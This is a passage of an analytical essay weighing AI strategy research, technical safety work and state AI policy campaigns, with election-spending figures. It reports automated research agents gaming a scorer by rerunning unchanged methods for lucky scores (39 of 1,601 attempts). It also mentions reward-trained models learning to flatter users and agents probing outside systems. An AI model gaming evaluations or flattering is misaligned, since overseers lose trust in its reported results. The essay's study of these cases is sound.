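Some errors in this work come to light quickly, such as the bug METR corrected within about a month. It will take longer to learn whether success at these tasks predicts success at most paid work. It is also hard to name a law or a grant that would have been different without the measurements.

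Training from human feedback had much larger effects, and people still disagree about whether they were good. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They then trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions as the robot's reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

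OpenAI later used the method on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November it released ChatGPT, which was trained in a similar way. The method made models better at following instructions, which made them easier to control and sell.

Critics think this commercial success sped up the race between companies, and they point out that a model trained to win approval may learn to flatter people. Christiano has defended the work, arguing among other things that holding it back would have kept models' abilities hidden for longer and made later progress more abrupt. An experiment can show within weeks that a model follows instructions better, but not what companies would have done in 2023 without ChatGPT. Whether this technical success did more good than harm is therefore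 a strategic question.

### What automated researchers leave for people to do

AI systems can now do some of this technical work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment with agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three authors were connected with Anthropic, which benefits if people believe its models can do research.

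Groups of five agents worked on ten known failures in small open models, one failure at a time. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means accepting a user's false belief. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. The agents then shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

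A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 27 per cent. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

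For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model on a further test that the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. A full 48-hour run of five agents would cost up to $960 in model fees, plus the cost of chips, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea.

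Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. That is less surprising given that an idea scores zero overall if it fails to improve even one test.

The agents' winning score was also the highest of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each was scored once with noise, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. With four methods, close to the number of human ideas per failure, the best score would be about one standard deviation above it. The unseen tests are good evidence that the agents' methods work, but the size of their lead over people is uncertain.

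More important for someone choosing a career, Chen and colleagues found that agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. One more person proposing fixes for failures that already have good tests may therefore add little, and could become even more replaceable during the years it takes them to train.

But people had chosen the ten failures and set up the tests. An agent cannot improve a score that nobody has defined, and a new or rare failure may have no test until someone notices it. Failures that appear only during days of independent work are also slow to measure. The agents also needed supervision. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

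So the experiment is a stronger reason to hire people who look for unmeasured dangers, build tests or supervise automated research than to hire people who improve scores on existing tests. Deciding which dangers need a test is partly strategy research, and an engineer who has tried to measure deception may be better prepared to decide than someone who has only written about deception.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

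Direct policy work has produced binding rules for AI developers in several American states, though the rules were usually weakened before they passed. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them before release and made the developers liable for certain harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, advocacy groups including Encode AI and the Secure AI Project helped it through the legislature.

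Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill seven months after its introduction, partly because it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might also be dangerous. He then asked a panel of experts for another approach. The panel recommended transparency and whistleblower protections, which gave Wiener a template for SB 53 and some political credibility. The experts' research reached the governor easily because he had asked for it.

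Wiener's office and the groups that co-sponsored SB 53 had a placeholder bill ready by January 2025. Companies argued over its definitions and scope until the final hours. Wiener agreed to limit the bill to the largest companies and removed a requirement for outside audits. The governor's office stepped in that August to settle the terms, and Newsom signed the law in September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

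The advocates quickly learned from the veto what this governor would not sign, but not whether testing, liability or audits would have prevented more harm than publication will. 80,000 Hours presents the concessions as an example of useful pragmatism, and they were probably necessary to pass a law. Whether the advocates kept the most valuable parts of the bill is a question for strategy research, and they had to choose what to keep without a good answer.

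In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and 80,000 Hours credits the Secure AI Project with a leading role. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million, and bring the bill closer to California's law. Illinois legislators considered their own frontier AI bill, SB 315.

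Laws still need defending after they are signed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after child safety advocates, artists, state officials and AI safety groups campaigned against the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes many safety and testing requirements.

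Congress could still override the California and New York laws. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from adding new obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover much of what SB 53 does. In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stronger state laws would survive.

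Both sides use research in the dispute over whether to override state AI laws. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. An advocate who wants to respond to the estimate needs someone who can check the economics.

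Outside audits also returned, in a weaker form. After a summer in which AI agents attacked or probed outside systems, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Wiener had given up a binding audit requirement a year earlier, and the accord shows that companies may volunteer to do something they resisted as a legal requirement.

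### What the money bought in November 2026

Both sides of this argument also tried to choose the legislators. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Leading the Future, funded by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, wants light federal regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these totals, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

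| Group | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future's better win rate is poor evidence that it spent its money better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had a 40 per cent chance. The expected number of winners would be 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4, or about 41, even if the group changed no votes.

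In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counts crypto and AI money together and finds that the side it backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This mainly reflects crypto spending, including more than $64 million on the losing side of one Senate race in Ohio. The AI money wasn't all on one side either. White lists Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado among the wins, but his support came from groups that favour AI regulation.

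*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both AI networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections and had fought each other mainly in the primaries. Their most expensive contest was Bores's run for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. The defeat removed a prominent advocate of regulation from the race, but it angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

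Helping a candidate win does not guarantee that they will support the donor's policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. By contrast, Rutinel and Wiener had both worked on state AI laws before Public First helped elect them to the House, so their donors had better evidence of their views. Even so, a federal law must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents need fewer allies to block a bill than supporters need to pass it.

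Public opinion may have mattered more than either network's money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres and that two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good. Advocates worried about a catastrophe may welcome this mood, but public anger makes some policies easier to pass whether or not they reduce the danger. A local ban, for example, can move a data centre to another town without making the AI system any safer.

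Assuming a strategy researcher costs $200,000 a year, Public First's $63 million could pay for 315 years of one researcher's work, or about six years of work by a field of 50 people. This doesn't show that the donors should have hired strategists, because few people can do that work well and election spending can't be delayed until more are available.

### Comparing the routes point by point

Technical workers usually find out that they are wrong sooner than policy workers or strategists do, if the question can be tested. Policy workers find out within months whether a governor will sign a bill, but may never find out whether the law prevented a disaster. Strategists can check the forecasts behind a recommendation, but seldom the recommendation itself. Because technical safety and governance research offer better feedback, 80,000 Hours suggests that people who want to do macrostrategy might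 try one of them first.

A technical researcher inside an AI company can sometimes put a result straight into a product, while policy workers rely more on relationships. An expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted would rather someone "meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages". Muehlhauser's preference for long investigations is nearly the opposite, but both can be right if someone summarizes the investigations without leaving out important doubts.

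Policy workers can also have an effect without passing laws. When OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit company, advocacy groups briefed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who eventually required several legal controls. 80,000 Hours expects strategists to be less involved in policy circles than AI governance researchers, and to have less say over the technology than safety researchers at a major company.

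The size of a field is a poor guide to how easily a new worker could be replaced. AI macrostrategy is a tiny field, but it also has few jobs. If the second-best applicant would have done 90 per cent as well, the person who gets the job adds only a tenth of the work's value, plus whatever the other applicant achieves elsewhere. Advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find good candidates as they grow, partly because advocates have no established training programme. A former legislative aide may therefore be harder to replace in advocacy than a talented analyst in strategy.

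Credit is easiest to assign when a technical researcher can run the same model with and without a new method. In policy work, several groups may claim credit for one law, and the governor may have wanted something similar anyway. A strategist's influence can be even harder to trace, because it passes through funders, advocates or engineers who have their own ideas.

Each kind of work can also do harm. A safety method may make a dangerous product easier to sell or give a company false confidence. A bad law can last for decades, and one poorly run meeting can make a busy office less willing to see other advocates. Strategists rarely act directly, but a wrong conclusion can misdirect many other people.

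| | Strategy research | Technical work | Direct policy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon errors show | Years for forecasts, perhaps never for recommendations | Days to months if a good test exists | Months for a failed bill, years or never for a law's effect on risk |
| Route to decision makers | Through funders, advocates, or strategists who take jobs in government | Through products, tests and published measurements | Direct contact, coalitions and elections |
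| Replaceability of one more worker | Low for exceptional people, high where several good applicants compete | Rising for work with clear scores, lower for finding new failures | Low for people with rare relationships or legislative experience |
| Attribution | Usually weak | Strong for a method's effect on a model, weak for its effect on the world | Moderate for the text of a law, weak for its effect on risk |
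| Main way to do harm | Sending many people after a bad goal | Speeding up dangerous systems or creating false confidence | Bad laws that last, backlash and lost access |

Technical work rates better in the table than strategy or policy work on feedback and attribution, but mostly for showing whether a method works on a model. There is only weak evidence that any of the three has made the world safer. A foundation that funds only what it can measure would therefore support a lot of useful technical work but might neglect the decisions that determine how companies use it.

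### Published rankings and changes of career

Published comparisons rarely measure strategy, technical and policy work on the same scale. 80,000 Hours reports a survey in which leaders in AI safety identified advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. The survey indicates where they saw a shortage, but not how much risk one more advocate would remove. 80,000 Hours recommends advocacy only to people who suit it and gives much the same advice about macrostrategy, so someone who suits both cannot use its reviews to choose between them.

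Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for human-level AI, left in October 2024 to do policy research and advocacy independently. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he found the company's limits on publishing too restrictive, wanted to be less biased, and had already given its leaders much of his advice. He expected to lose some access to information about the newest systems, but thought the public evidence was enough to justify urgency.

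Brundage was also unsure about many policies. He considered many existing ideas bad or too vague to judge, especially those on international competition. He thought others, such as more money for the agency that enforces chip export controls, lacked only awareness or political will. He didn't think the field had to finish all its research before starting advocacy, because the right next step differed between proposals.

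Brundage also changed his mind about forecasting. He had once told effective altruists that it wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, because many good policies don't depend on exactly when powerful AI arrives. He later decided that most policymakers won't act unless they feel some urgency. On this view, a forecast can be valuable even if it doesn't change which policy to choose, because it persuades people to act sooner. Urgency could also help a bad policy pass.

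Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction, leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025. According to Forethought's short profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he works at Anthropic on the constitution for Claude, which describes how the company's AI should behave. He had been writing about alignment abstractly and wanted to see what putting his ideas into practice would involve. He also wanted to work more closely with the people most likely to do it.

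Carlsmith gave a serious argument against his own choice, which is that better instructions may do little to help if the main danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked, and he believed his own work could be worthwhile even if the company was not. He accepted shares in Anthropic for the time being and acknowledged that they could bias him.

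Karnofsky has moved between these kinds of work more often. He took leave from Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work on safety standards for AI companies, moved to the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Like Carlsmith, he moved closer to the people building AI, whereas Brundage wanted more distance from them. None of the three claimed to have answered the main strategic questions before moving. Their explanations are a biased sample, because people who stay in strategy research rarely publish their reasons for staying.

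Each of these jobs offers evidence that is harder to get in the others. A company employee can see which safeguards are kept under a product deadline, while an independent researcher can publish that a safeguard has failed without asking the company's permission. A strategist who spends a whole career in one of them will probably miss some of this, so moving between them can be part of the research.

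### When each kind of worker adds most

The three kinds of work depend on one another. SB 53 makes companies publish how they manage dangerous capabilities, but the public won't learn much from their reports if technical researchers cannot detect those capabilities. The automated researchers need people to decide which failures matter. Advocates rely on strategists to find proposals that would help if adopted, and strategists need advocates to tell them which ones a governor would sign.

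An example with invented figures shows how this affects the next hire. Suppose strategists produce ten proposals a year, technical researchers can supply working tests for eight, and six advocates can get three passed into law. Another technical researcher would add no laws that year, because advocates already have more workable proposals than they can promote. Another advocate would add half a law a year, until there are enough advocates to promote all eight testable proposals.

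Now suppose that a good law is worth +1, a harmful law is worth −1, and a third of the proposals are harmful. The three laws adopted each year are then worth 2 − 1 = 1 in total. One more advocate raises this to about 1.17, a gain of 0.17. A strategist adds 2 each time they persuade the advocates to replace a harmful proposal with a good one. If one harmful law would otherwise be adopted each year, the strategist adds more than the new advocate by getting more than one in twelve of these laws replaced.

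The answer changes if only one proposal in thirty is harmful. Another advocate then adds 0.5 × (29/30 − 1/30), or about 0.47 a year, while even a strategist who caught every harmful proposal would add only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. So a shortage of advocates is a good reason to hire one if most proposals are sound, but a weaker reason if many could backfire. The calculation depends on the strategist recognising harmful proposals and the advocates listening, and earlier evidence gives reason to doubt both.

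This helps explain why informed people disagree about hiring. Green-Lowe has measures like audits and whistleblower protection in mind, while someone else might study plans to slow AI. The two could agree on how many people work in each field and still recommend opposite hires.

The kind of work in shortest supply can also change quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took full control of six more states. Their new leaders have not settled how to handle AI, and some incoming committee chairs oppose a special House panel to protect their own authority. Lau and colleagues think states may act before Congress does. Advocates who spent 2025 looking for a legislator to sponsor a bill may by 2027 need someone to draft one, and an engineer to tell the sponsor whether the tests it requires exist.
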